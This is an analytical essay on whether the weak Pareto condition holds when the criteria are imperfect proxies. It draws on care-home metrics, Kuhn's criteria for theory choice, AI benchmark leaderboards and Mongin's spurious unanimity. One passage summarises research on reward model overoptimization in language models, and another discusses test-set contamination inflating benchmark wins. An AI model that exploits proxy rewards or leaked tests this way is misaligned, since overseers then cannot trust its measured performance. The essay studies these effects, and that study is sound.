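# When every proxy criterion agrees: weak Pareto over imperfect measures and the risk of endorsing Goodharted outcomes

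## What it means for every criterion to agree

Weak Pareto is a condition from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one. It requires the combined ranking to put option x above option y whenever every individual ranking puts x strictly above y. The individual rankings originally belonged to people, such as voters or committee members, but philosophers, engineers and computer scientists now apply the same condition to rankings by criteria such as accuracy, safety or cost. The condition is harder to defend for criteria, because many of them are only stand-ins for what the chooser cares about.

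Suppose a family wants a care home for an elderly father and compares two homes, x and y, on three published figures: falls per resident, residents found wandering at night, and quarrels between residents. Home x has the lower number on all three, so the family picks it. But x's numbers are low because its staff keep residents in their chairs for most of the day and sedate them in the evening. The father would have been better off at y. Nobody falsified the figures, and the family didn't have to weigh falls against quarrels, because x did better on all three.

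### The rule for people and the rule for scores

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard formal definition of weak Pareto. Here $xP_iy$ means that person $i$ strictly prefers x to y, and $xPy$ means that the overall ranking puts x strictly above y. Weak Pareto holds if, for every list of individual rankings that the procedure accepts and every pair x and y, $xP_iy$ for all $i$ implies $xPy$. The condition is "weak" because it applies only when everybody strictly prefers x to y, and not when even one person is indifferent.

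The economist Kenneth Arrow made it one of the five conditions of his impossibility theorem of 1951. The other four are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure must handle every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result must run from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of x and y may depend only on how the inputs rank x and y.
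- Non-dictatorship: no single input may settle every strict overall preference by itself.

With three or more options and at least two inputs, no procedure meets all five conditions. Philosophers have since applied this result to criteria, for instance in the choice between scientific theories. Weak Pareto can seem to need the least defence of the five. Arrow thought it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

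That argument applies to people, because overriding a unanimous electorate denies every voter something they want. A statistic such as a fall count has no preferences to override, so the rule needs a different justification when applied to criteria, even where its wording stays the same. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) as voters and states weak Pareto for them: if every metric ranks model A over model A′, the collective ranking must do so as well. The metrics in its main example include accuracy, time and length in bytes, with lower numbers better for the last two. A user may well want accuracy for its own sake, but hardly anyone wants fewer bytes except as a means to something else.

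### Constitutive and proxy criteria

A constitutive criterion is part of what makes an option better. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) start from this reading in *Generating Objectives* when they write that a person's objectives can capture what is "better" for that person. Their example is a summer vacation on which someone hopes to see a new part of the country, get outdoors and keep costs under control. If the traveller wants nothing else, a trip that does better on all three is better for them overall.

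A proxy criterion is a measurable stand-in for something valued, and the two can diverge. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective. The same figure can directly measure what one chooser values and be a proxy for another. A man with brittle bones has good reason to value having fewer falls in itself, while his daughter may use the fall count as a proxy for how attentive the staff are.

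Published figures are not labeled as objectives or proxies. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* points out that in many decisions the chooser receives a ready-made list of attributes and has no chance to consider her fundamental objectives. The paper explores a remedy in which she names her objectives afterwards and then estimates how well the attributes predict each one. The family skipped that step. They cared about the father's wellbeing, which this report calls the true value of the choice to distinguish it from any score that stands for it.

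### When the rule is a theorem

For constitutive criteria, weak Pareto follows from three assumptions. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the criteria, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the scores that measure them, and $V$ the true value.

- Completeness: true value depends on the listed criteria and nothing else, so $V(a) = F(c_1(a), \dots, c_n(a))$ for every option $a$.
- Monotonicity: $F$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a rise in any one criterion, with the rest held fixed, raises $F$.
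- Exactness: $s_i(x) > s_i(y)$ only if $c_i(x) > c_i(y)$.

Now suppose x beats y on every score. By exactness, x also beats y on every criterion. Replacing y's criterion values with x's one at a time raises $F$ at each step, by monotonicity. By completeness, $F$ equals $V(y)$ before the first replacement and $V(x)$ after the last. So $V(x) > V(y)$, and any ranking that follows true value must rank x above y.

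Unanimity is appealing mostly because it makes the trade-offs irrelevant. When every criterion agrees, the chooser doesn't need to know the weights in $F$, or how many quarrels are as bad as one fall.

If the list omits a criterion, the completeness condition fails. True value is now $F(c_1, \dots, c_n, c_{n+1})$. Replacing y's scores with x's on the first $n$ criteria still raises it, but replacing the last score may lower it by more than the others added. For example, if true value is a simple sum, and x beats y by one point on each of the three published figures but loses by five points on freedom to move about, then x is two points worse. Measuring falls more carefully would not help, because the fall count was already correct. The theorem applies again only if x does at least as well as y on whatever the list omits. A chooser who cannot check that can keep improving every listed attribute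 while an unlisted one gets worse.

Error in the scores breaks exactness instead. If $s_i = c_i + e_i$, the gap between two options' scores is the real gap plus the gap between their errors, so the order reverses when the errors favor the worse option by more than the real gap. Several scores can all err in the same direction if their errors have one source. Suppose two scores both measure $V$ directly but share an error $e$, which counts twice in the second: $s_1 = V + e$ and $s_2 = V + 2e$. Option y has a true value of 10 and no error, so it scores 10 and 10. Option x has a true value of 9 and an error of 2, so it scores 11 and 13, beating y on both scores despite being worse. (Anyone who knew how the error entered could undo it, because $2s_1 - s_2 = V$, which gives 9 for x.) A shared failure is a single cause, such as a common bias, a missing consideration, or sedation in the care home,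 that makes several proxies wrong in the same direction.

It is also unsafe to assume monotonicity, meaning that a better score always indicates a better outcome. Fewer falls in a care home are better up to a point, but if there are none at all, the residents probably aren't walking.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to raise the scores. Once somebody does, Goodhart's law applies. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Keith Hoskin reformulated the law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the new version.

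In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest score selects partly for noise. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant set out the four variants, uses basketball as an example. Height is correlated with ability, but the best player in the example is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

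In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height tends to help in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled on the court.

Causal Goodhart arises when the chooser intervenes on the system and the intervention changes how proxy and goal are connected. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills before two correlated tests. This alters a shared cause of the two results, so their correlation is likely to drop. A headmaster who treated the two marks as separate signs of learning could see both rise after a term in which the students learned little besides test-taking.

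Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that regressional noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection about noise matters for weak Pareto. Garrabrant notes that when noise is the only problem, the option with the largest proxy value is still the best choice, even though it will turn out worse than its score suggests. A Goodharted outcome is one that scores well because somebody selected it for its score, while its true value is no better or is worse. It usually requires more than noise.

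### Two given options and the best of many

The proof above compares x with y regardless of where x came from, but with proxies the origin of x matters a great deal. The same margin over y is weaker evidence that x is better when x is the top scorer among thousands of candidates than when x and y are two care homes that already stood in the town before anyone looked at the figures.

Garrabrant's post gives a simple model of why this happens. Suppose a proxy and a goal are positively correlated, and the feasible options fill a ball of fixed radius. A search draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. With a few draws, it tends to find options that are good on both measures. With an enormous number of draws, it finds the point on the edge of the ball where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is back at zero. The correlation still holds among typical options,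 but the search no longer returns typical options.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall of this sort in language models. A reward model is a model trained to score an AI system's outputs as human raters would. Gao and his co-authors let one large reward model play the part of the human raters (the "gold" standard) and trained other reward models on its verdicts as proxies. They then had a language model write $n$ answers to a prompt and kept the answer with the highest proxy score. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, following

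$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain is lost. The researchers arrived at the formula using $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. With well-behaved noise alone, the gold score would never have fallen, so they concluded that either the noise was less well-behaved or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved. Since the gold standard was itself a model, we cannot tell from the experiment when human raters would have started to object.

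How much selection is too much depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If it has thick tails, so that huge errors are not very rare, that correlation can turn negative. For the thick-tailed case, they suggest never selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

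Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. In what they call the benign case, both are normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Harder selection then keeps raising the expected goal, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls toward zero. In their thick-tailed example, large discrepancies occur with small values of the goal, and harder selection drives the goal to its minimum. They also suggest that combining several proxies might help by averaging out the errors, but leave this to future work. Averaging removes errors that differ from proxy to proxy, but not errors that all the proxies share, as in the sedatives example.

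Hard selection on a proxy is therefore not always disastrous, but a good correlation among ordinary options doesn't justify it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide, which seems right.

### Axiom or presumption

If the overall ranking is supposed to follow true value, the care home example is enough to refute weak Pareto as an axiom for proxy criteria, because an axiom admits no exceptions. Weak Pareto is open to dispute even when applied to people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and Amartya Sen argued that respecting unanimous preferences could be too much to demand on moral grounds. Sen was worried about the information such a rule excludes, such as people's motives and rights. When applied to criteria, the rule excludes everything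 except the scores, so it doesn't take into account how an option achieved them.

One way to soften an axiom is to count how often a system breaks it, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes for judging AI systems by Pareto efficiency and similar conditions. This still treats each violation as a defect. Another way is to replace the axiom with a presumption. Unanimity is then a reason to choose x, perhaps a very strong one, but evidence can defeat it, and in that case choosing y is not a defect.

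We can calculate the strength of the presumption, at least in a toy case. Suppose that one of the two homes, x or y, is better on all three criteria, that the family initially thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, and that each figure ranks the pair correctly four times in five. If the errors are independent, all three figures favour x with probability 0.512 when x is better and 0.008 when y is, so the odds on x are 64 to 1. If a single cause makes the figures right or wrong together, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the odds are 4 to 1, the same as with one figure. If the owner of x kept adjusting the daily routine until all three figures beat y's, and would have succeeded whichever home was better, the agreement was certain in advance and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

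A report that every criterion favours x leaves four questions open. The first is what the inputs were: whether they were people or scores, whether the criteria were constitutive or proxies, and what the list left out. The second is why they agreed. x may be better, the inputs may share a failure, or, if they are people, they may recommend the same thing for conflicting reasons, which the philosopher Philippe Mongin calls spurious unanimity. The third is how strongly anyone had selected x for its scores before the comparison. The fourth is what check would have revealed the failure. In the family's case, an unannounced visit in the middle of the afternoon would have revealed it.

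## Choosing between scientific theories by Kuhn's criteria

Philosophers of science have argued for years about whether Arrow's conditions apply to criteria as well as to voters. The argument goes back to an essay of 1977 in which the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for a good theory:

- Accuracy: the theory agrees with the observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
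- Scope: it covers a wide range of facts.
- Simplicity: it accounts for them with few assumptions or adjustable quantities.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new findings.

Kuhn denied that his five criteria settle which theory to choose. Two scientists can agree on the criteria and on how each theory scores, and still choose differently because one gives simplicity more weight. He concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for theory choice, meaning that there are many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no good way to single one out.

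### Criteria in the place of voters

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) models Kuhn's problem as an election in which the criteria are the voters and the theories are the candidates. Simplicity, for instance, ranks the theories by the relation "at least as simple as". Okasha assumes that every criterion can rank every pair of theories, but admits this is an idealization for scope, because two theories may each have consequences that the other lacks. A theory choice rule takes one ranking per criterion and returns an overall ranking.

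He then finds Arrow's conditions as reasonable for criteria as for voters. By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet them all when there are three or more theories. Kuhn thought that scientists had too many acceptable algorithms, but this argument implies that they have none.

Scientists do seem to choose between theories rationally, so Okasha looks for a way out and finds one in Amartya Sen's work. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, which show that one theory is simpler than another but not by how much. Sen proved that the impossibility can disappear if the inputs are numbers that can be compared across individuals. Okasha's main illustration is Bayesian inference, which scores a theory $T$ on two criteria. The prior, $P(T)$, is the theory's probability before the evidence $E$ comes in. The likelihood, $P(E \mid T)$, is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Bayesians rank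 theories by the product $P(T) \times P(E \mid T)$. His other illustration, the Akaike criterion from statistics, takes the logarithm of the likelihood and subtracts the number of free parameters, the quantities one can adjust to make a theory fit the data.

This way out of the impossibility keeps weak Pareto, since both rules satisfy it. A theory with a higher prior and a higher likelihood has a higher product of the two, and a theory with a higher likelihood and fewer parameters has a higher Akaike score.

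### What the critics dispute

Okasha's main discussion of weak Pareto is three sentences long. He writes that it "seems undeniable", states it for Kuhn's criteria, and adds that it seems as obvious as the version for voters. Earlier, he remarks that no rational scientist could use an algorithm that selects a theory that loses on all five criteria. For voters, he also gives the reason that social choices should reflect what people want, but this reason doesn't apply to criteria.

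His critics attack other parts of the argument. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply, Stegenga (2015) thinks that the impossibility is real and that Sen's method offers no general escape from it. He argues that most of the criteria yield only rankings. We might call Lavoisier's oxygen theory more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory, but it would be meaningless to ask whether that gap is larger than the one between Aristotle's theory of motion and that of the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme. He also argues that we can't compare support from one criterion with support from another. He refers to Okasha's reasons for weak Pareto and counts it, along with unrestricted domain and non-dictatorship, among the "very basic norms of inductive inference".

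Michael Morreau rejects unrestricted domain. His simple model, Toy Science, has two criteria, fit to data and simplicity. Any ranking by fit is possible, because fit depends on how the data turn out, but rankings by simplicity are fixed. If Copernicus's theory is computationally simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that could handle the reverse. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but points out that an impossibility may survive with fewer possible rankings. He reports a partial answer by the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one fixed and one free, neither of which allows ties. Some rules then meet Arrow's remaining conditions, but among any three theories there is at least one pair that a single criterion always settles by itself. Throughout this exchange, weak Pareto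 remains one of the conditions that an acceptable rule must meet.

Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, surveys several other proposals. Marcel Weber would drop non-dictatorship and make fruitfulness the deciding criterion. Davide Rizza would consider how far apart two theories stand in each ranking, as the Borda count does, which conflicts with independence. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed in 2016 that scientists grade theories on every criterion using a shared set of verdicts, so that a grade for accuracy is comparable with one for scope. Their method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, including weak Pareto. The debate continues in Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026), which again discusses criteria in the role of voters.

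None of these proposals gives up weak Pareto, probably because they all start from Kuhn's problem of what to do when the criteria conflict. Weak Pareto doesn't apply when accuracy favors one theory and simplicity another, so examples of conflict give no reason to examine it.

### A false theory that wins on all five

Whether weak Pareto is undeniable depends on what Kuhn's criteria are for. Stegenga writes that most of the virtues philosophers discuss "constitute the goodness of theories". If they do, they are constitutive criteria. If the list is also complete, the proof in the previous section shows that a theory that does better on all of them is a better theory.

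Stegenga's own observation that philosophers don't agree on the list is a reason to doubt that proviso. Bas van Fraassen's list includes explanatory power, and Helen Longino's includes applicability to human needs. Stegenga suggests that this disagreement may not matter, because a version of Arrow's theorem holds for any reasonable list. But it matters for weak Pareto, because a theory can beat its rival on all five of Kuhn's criteria and lose on applicability to human needs. It would then have unanimous support on Kuhn's list but not on Longino's.

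Unanimity also depends on how finely we divide the criteria, and adding a criterion can only make it harder to reach. Kuhn observed that Copernicus's theory used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting the planets' positions with it took just as much labor. Okasha proposes treating mathematical economy and ease of calculation as separate criteria. The two theories then tie on ease of calculation, so weak Pareto doesn't apply to the pair, whatever the other criteria show.

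The other possibility is that the criteria are signs of something else. Stegenga's own illustration suggests this, since people usually think simpler theories are more probable, other things being equal, which makes simplicity evidence that a theory is true. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whom Okasha discusses, held that accuracy is an end in itself and that the other criteria are valuable only as reliable indicators of accuracy. Okasha considers this view as a reason to make accuracy a dictator, but he rejects making it one because real data contain noise, and a theory that fits the data perfectly also fits the noise.

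Ordinary over-fitting poses little threat to weak Pareto. A theory that fits the noise usually needs extra parameters, so it scores worse on simplicity and the criteria disagree. The dangerous errors make a false theory look accurate without making it more complicated.

Suppose physicists are comparing two theories about heat and metal. According to Theory A, every solid metal expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. Theory B covers only iron. According to Theory B, iron expands a little faster as it gets hotter, so its expansion at $t$ degrees is proportional to $t + t^2/1000$. Suppose also that B is true, and that mercury and the other metals happen to follow the same curve as iron.

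The physicists measure temperature with a mercury thermometer. Its maker marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into 100 equal degrees because, according to the accepted theory of heat, mercury expands evenly. At a true temperature of 50 degrees, the mercury and the iron have both completed $52.5/110$ of their expansion, or 47.7%. The thermometer therefore reads 47.7, and theory A's prediction of 47.7% for the iron is exactly right. From the same reading, theory B predicts about 45.5%. The mercury and the iron match in this way at every temperature between freezing and boiling, so a plot of the iron's expansion against the thermometer reading is a straight line.

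Theory A is more accurate on these data, is simpler, agrees with the accepted theory of heat and covers more metals. It is also more fruitful, because it suggests experiments on copper and silver, each of which produces another straight line. A is therefore better on all five criteria, but it is false. This is a shared failure, because the data and the background theory both rest on the mistaken assumption that mercury expands evenly. That assumption explains A's lead in accuracy, consistency and fruitfulness. A really is simpler and broader, but in this case neither advantage has anything to do with truth. A thermometer that worked on a different principle would have exposed the mistake.

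### Whether the criteria or the rule are at fault

A defender of weak Pareto can reply that theory A was never accurate. It agreed with the readings of a bad thermometer, and accuracy means agreement with the actual temperatures. Once the physicists use the right temperatures, A loses on accuracy, the criteria no longer agree, and weak Pareto no longer implies that they should choose A. On this view, the example discredits the physicists' criteria, or the way they scored the theories, but not weak Pareto applied to the true criteria.

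Bayesian inference gives this reply some formal support. Suppose A has a prior of 0.6 and B of 0.4, and the physicists put the likelihood of their readings at 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. A leads on both criteria, and the products of prior and likelihood are 0.30 for A and 0.04 for B. When the physicists learn how mercury really expands, they recalculate the likelihoods as 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B. Even if A keeps its higher prior, B now leads with a product of 0.20 to A's 0.06. The rule satisfied weak Pareto before and after the discovery, and only its inputs changed.

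The reply is that Arrow's theorem, as used in this debate, applies to the inputs people have. Okasha's rule takes as input rankings of theories by simplicity, accuracy and Kuhn's other criteria. When he needs a specific measure of accuracy, he uses the sum of the squared distances between the data points and the theory's predictions. Scientists can calculate this sum from their readings, but when the thermometer is wrong, they can't calculate how well the theory agrees with the true temperatures.

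Even the calculated figure depends on a choice of formula. Stegenga notes that one could add up fourth powers of the distances instead of squares. Okasha answers that squares have many desirable properties but grants that other measures of fit may rank theories differently. Suppose that theory C misses each of four data points by 2, while theory D hits three of them exactly and misses the last by 3. The squares add up to 16 for C and 9 for D, so D is more accurate. The fourth powers add up to 64 for C and 81 for D, so C is more accurate. If D also wins on Kuhn's other four criteria, then all five favor it when accuracy is measured with squares, but only four do when it is measured with fourth powers. It is hard to believe that rationality requires a scientist to prefer D just because she chose to use squares.

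The defender is right that weak Pareto holds for criteria that together make a theory better, if the scores are correct. But a scientist can't tell from the scores alone whether either condition is met. And if the defender attributes every failure to a wrong choice of criteria, no case could count against the rule, so it also can't help a scientist decide when to trust her scores.

The critic is right that a theory can win on every available score and be false, but that doesn't make the physicists irrational. They had only their readings and the accepted theory to go on, and neither gave them a reason to prefer B, so Okasha's remark about what a rational scientist could do holds for people in their position. It is less convincing for a physicist who has good reason to distrust the thermometer but can't correct the old readings, perhaps because the instrument has since broken. All five rankings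 still favor A, but she can reasonably treat their agreement as a presumption and set it aside. She could express her doubt by changing the Bayesian likelihoods, but the input would then be her own judgment of the evidence rather than the plain fit between theory and readings.

### Engineering designs and AI models

Maarten Franssen argued in 2005, as Gaertner reports, that Arrow's theorem also applies directly to engineering design. An engineer who compares car bodies by several criteria has the same problem as a scientist who compares theories that way, and so does a team of engineers who are responsible for different features. Franssen noted that criteria, unlike voters, rarely count equally. Unequal weights make no difference to weak Pareto, which applies only when every criterion ranks one option above another.

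Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson, who deny that Arrow's theorem limits engineering design, point out that designs have to satisfy constraints, such as a maximum stress beyond which they break. If an engineer ranks two shelf brackets by weight, cost and ease of assembly, the thinner one can win on all three and still break under a heavy load. A competent engineer would rule it out before ranking the brackets, because the three criteria don't include everything she cares about.

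The pattern recurs in AI benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues, who treat metrics as voters, apply Arrow's framework to HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for language models answering questions in 57 subjects. For three of the models, the results in formal logic were as follows:

| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
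| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

Two of the three metrics favor GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, two favor Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and two favor GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, so majority voting produces a cycle. The researchers found at least one set of three accuracy and efficiency metrics that produces such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

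They propose giving up unrestricted domain, which they argue is unreasonable for benchmarks because metrics behave systematically and some of the trade-offs between them are well known. They look instead for structure in the rankings, such as single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that, on every metric, scores keep falling as one moves away from the best model in either direction. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. They show that majority voting can produce a well-behaved overall ranking when the rankings have this structure. Majority voting also satisfies weak Pareto, a condition they state without questioning, because a unanimous vote is a majority.

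Yet a model can win unanimously because it has already seen the test. Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published test questions. Suppose model A can answer 70% of new questions in each subject and model B only 60%, but B's training text included half of the test questions in every subject, with their answers. If B remembers them all, it gets that half right and 60% of the other half, so it scores 80% in every subject to A's 70%. Gordienko and colleagues mention that their framework also allows tasks to be the voters, and if the 57 subjects vote, B wins by 57 to 0. All 57 votes result from B having seen the questions, and A would score higher on questions written after both models finished training.

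A check for single-peakedness would not detect this. If every metric ranks the models in the same order, the rankings are automatically single-peaked, since the models can be lined up from best to worst. A benchmark that leaked into one model's training text could therefore look unusually well-behaved. Gordienko and her co-authors examine benchmark-specific training in a separate study of how robust benchmark rankings are. A leaderboard ranks models by their results on the test, even if one can say, as with the thermometer, that B has only done better on this test and isn't really more accurate.

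### Dropping weak Pareto

If weak Pareto can fail for proxies, it is tempting to drop it and hope that Arrow's impossibility goes away too. The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that dropping it helps very little. He replaced weak Pareto with a much weaker condition, non-imposition, which says that for any options x and y there is some combination of input rankings that puts x at least level with y overall. Suppose that a rule meets this condition together with unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, and that there are at least three options. Wilson proved that the rule must then do one of the following:

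- obey a dictator;
- obey an inverse dictator, meaning an input whose every strict preference the overall ranking reverses;
- declare all the options tied, whatever the inputs.

Dropping weak Pareto removes the contradiction with non-dictatorship, but the rules it newly allows are useless. If simplicity were an inverse dictator, scientists would have to prefer the more complicated of any two theories, however well the simpler one did on everything else. If all theories were always tied, there would be no point in collecting data.

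The physicists need a rule that follows unanimous criteria in most cases but departs from them when the criteria share an error. A rule that receives only rankings can't do this, because the thermometer's defect doesn't appear in any ranking. Five criteria that favor a true theory give the rule the same input as five criteria that favor theory A.

The physicists could use outside evidence to put B above A regardless of the five rankings. That would impose part of the result, which Wilson's condition rules out, so his theorem would not apply to the whole ranking. But it would still apply to any three theories among which they had imposed nothing, because independence allows us to consider those three on their own. The case against weak Pareto as an axiom therefore rests on its potential to favor the worse theory, whether or not dropping it helps avoid Arrow's theorem. To avoid the theorem,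 scientists still have to restrict the possible rankings, as Morreau does, or use more information than rankings contain, as Okasha suggests.

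## Mongin's bridge and urn

A rule that receives only rankings can't account for what produced them, such as a bad thermometer. Philippe Mongin made a related objection to the Pareto principle for people, which depends on what they prefer but not why. Two groups can want the same thing for contradictory reasons, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called spurious unanimity. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it had influenced other work before *Economics and Philosophy* published it, online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

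Everyone in Mongin's examples can state their reasons and draws the right conclusion from them. The problem comes from how those reasons are spread across the group.

### Opposite beliefs and opposite values

A poor country, L, shares a river border with a fast-growing, westernized neighbor, T. L has old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. An international organization will pay for a bridge across the river as soon as the people of L agree to it. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, which they want. The other group wants to keep the old way of life. They think L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening how they live. Everybody in L therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organization should not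 use their agreement to justify building it.

He models the disagreement with subjective expected utility theory. Each person $i$ has a probability $P_i$ for every event and a utility $U_i$ for every consequence, and prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Let $c$ be the end of the old way of life and $c'$ its survival, and let $E$ be the event that T's businessmen take a strong interest in L. Building the bridge (option $a$) leads to $c$ if $E$ occurs and to $c'$ otherwise. Not building it (option $b$) leads to $c'$ if $E$ occurs and to $c$ otherwise. To make the last outcome fit the story, suppose that if the businessmen stay away and there is no bridge, L's young people leave for lack of modern conveniences and the old way of life dies out anyway.

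The difference in expected utility between the two options is then a product:

$$EU_i(a) - EU_i(b) = [P_i(E) - P_i(\text{not } E)] \times [U_i(c) - U_i(c')].$$

For somebody who thinks $E$ likely and prefers $c$, both brackets are positive. For somebody who thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $c'$, both are negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. With illustrative numbers for one member of each group, the calculation looks like this:

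| | Probability of $E$ | Utility if the old life ends | Utility if it survives | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizer | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Traditionalist | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both prefer the bridge by the same margin, but only because they disagree about the facts. If they came to share a probability for $E$, the traditionalist would oppose the bridge if that probability were above one half, and the modernizer would oppose it if that probability were below one half.

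In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory, events can be divided as finely as one likes. Mongin shows that two people can then have infinitely many spurious agreements if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, mentions two sides who both want to go to war because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who are both happy to adopt a two-thirds rule because each camp believes it includes more than two thirds of the voters.

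### Why the agreement gives an observer no reason

Mongin's argument concerns an observer, such as the international organization, who has to judge whether the bridge is better than no bridge. He thinks that any defensible version of the Pareto principle has to respect three claims:

- (i) The observer must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
- (ii) People's preferences between the options are not in themselves such a reason.
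- (iii) The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

By claim (ii), everyone in L preferring the bridge doesn't give the observer a reason to endorse it. By claim (iii), the observer can otherwise use only the people's own reasons, and these conflict. To side with one group, the observer would need a further principle for settling the conflict, which claim (iii) rules out. So the observer has no reason to endorse the bridge or to reject it.

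Although both groups recommend the bridge, it still matters who is right, because a group can be right about T's businessmen and wrong about the value of the old way of life. Suppose the observer agrees with the modernizers that $E$ has a probability of 0.8 and with the traditionalists that the old life is worth keeping. Then building the bridge has an expected utility of 0.2 and not building it 0.8, so the observer rejects the bridge that both groups recommend.

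A defender of the Pareto principle will probably dispute claim (ii). Arrow thought that rejecting the principle meant denying people what they want, which implies that their wanting something is a reason for it. Mongin replies that a preference may express only a taste, and that people can prefer what is bad for them, as a smoker who would be better off quitting does. He also draws what seems a fair distinction between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. A unanimous vote in L might make the bridge legitimate without making it a good idea.

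Mongin also gives a version of the bridge example without uncertainty. Everybody knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the old life to end but would rather not help the poor, who may then demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but would rather keep the old life. Suppose the cynics value the end of the old life at +3 and the comfort of the poor at −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3. Both groups then value the bridge at +2. An observer who shared the sentimentalists' regret about the old life (−1) and the cynics' dislike of helping the poor (−1) would value it at −2.

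This version is less convincing than the original. In the original, at least one group will be disappointed, because the old way of life can't both end and survive. In this version, the cynics and the sentimentalists will both get exactly what they expect, and both will think the bridge was worth building. Adding up their valuations also favors the bridge, although Mongin would point out that adding them up is itself a principle for settling the conflict. Many economists who reject the Pareto principle for cases like the original bridge accept it when people agree about the probabilities or there is no uncertainty.

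### Agreement on reasons, and the urn

If conflicting reasons are the problem, the obvious remedy is to count a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the reasons for it. Mongin considers a restricted principle of this kind, on which a unanimous preference under uncertainty is compelling for the observer if and only if the individuals agree on both the probability rankings and the utility rankings behind it. The people of L agree on neither, so under this principle their shared wish for a bridge is not compelling.

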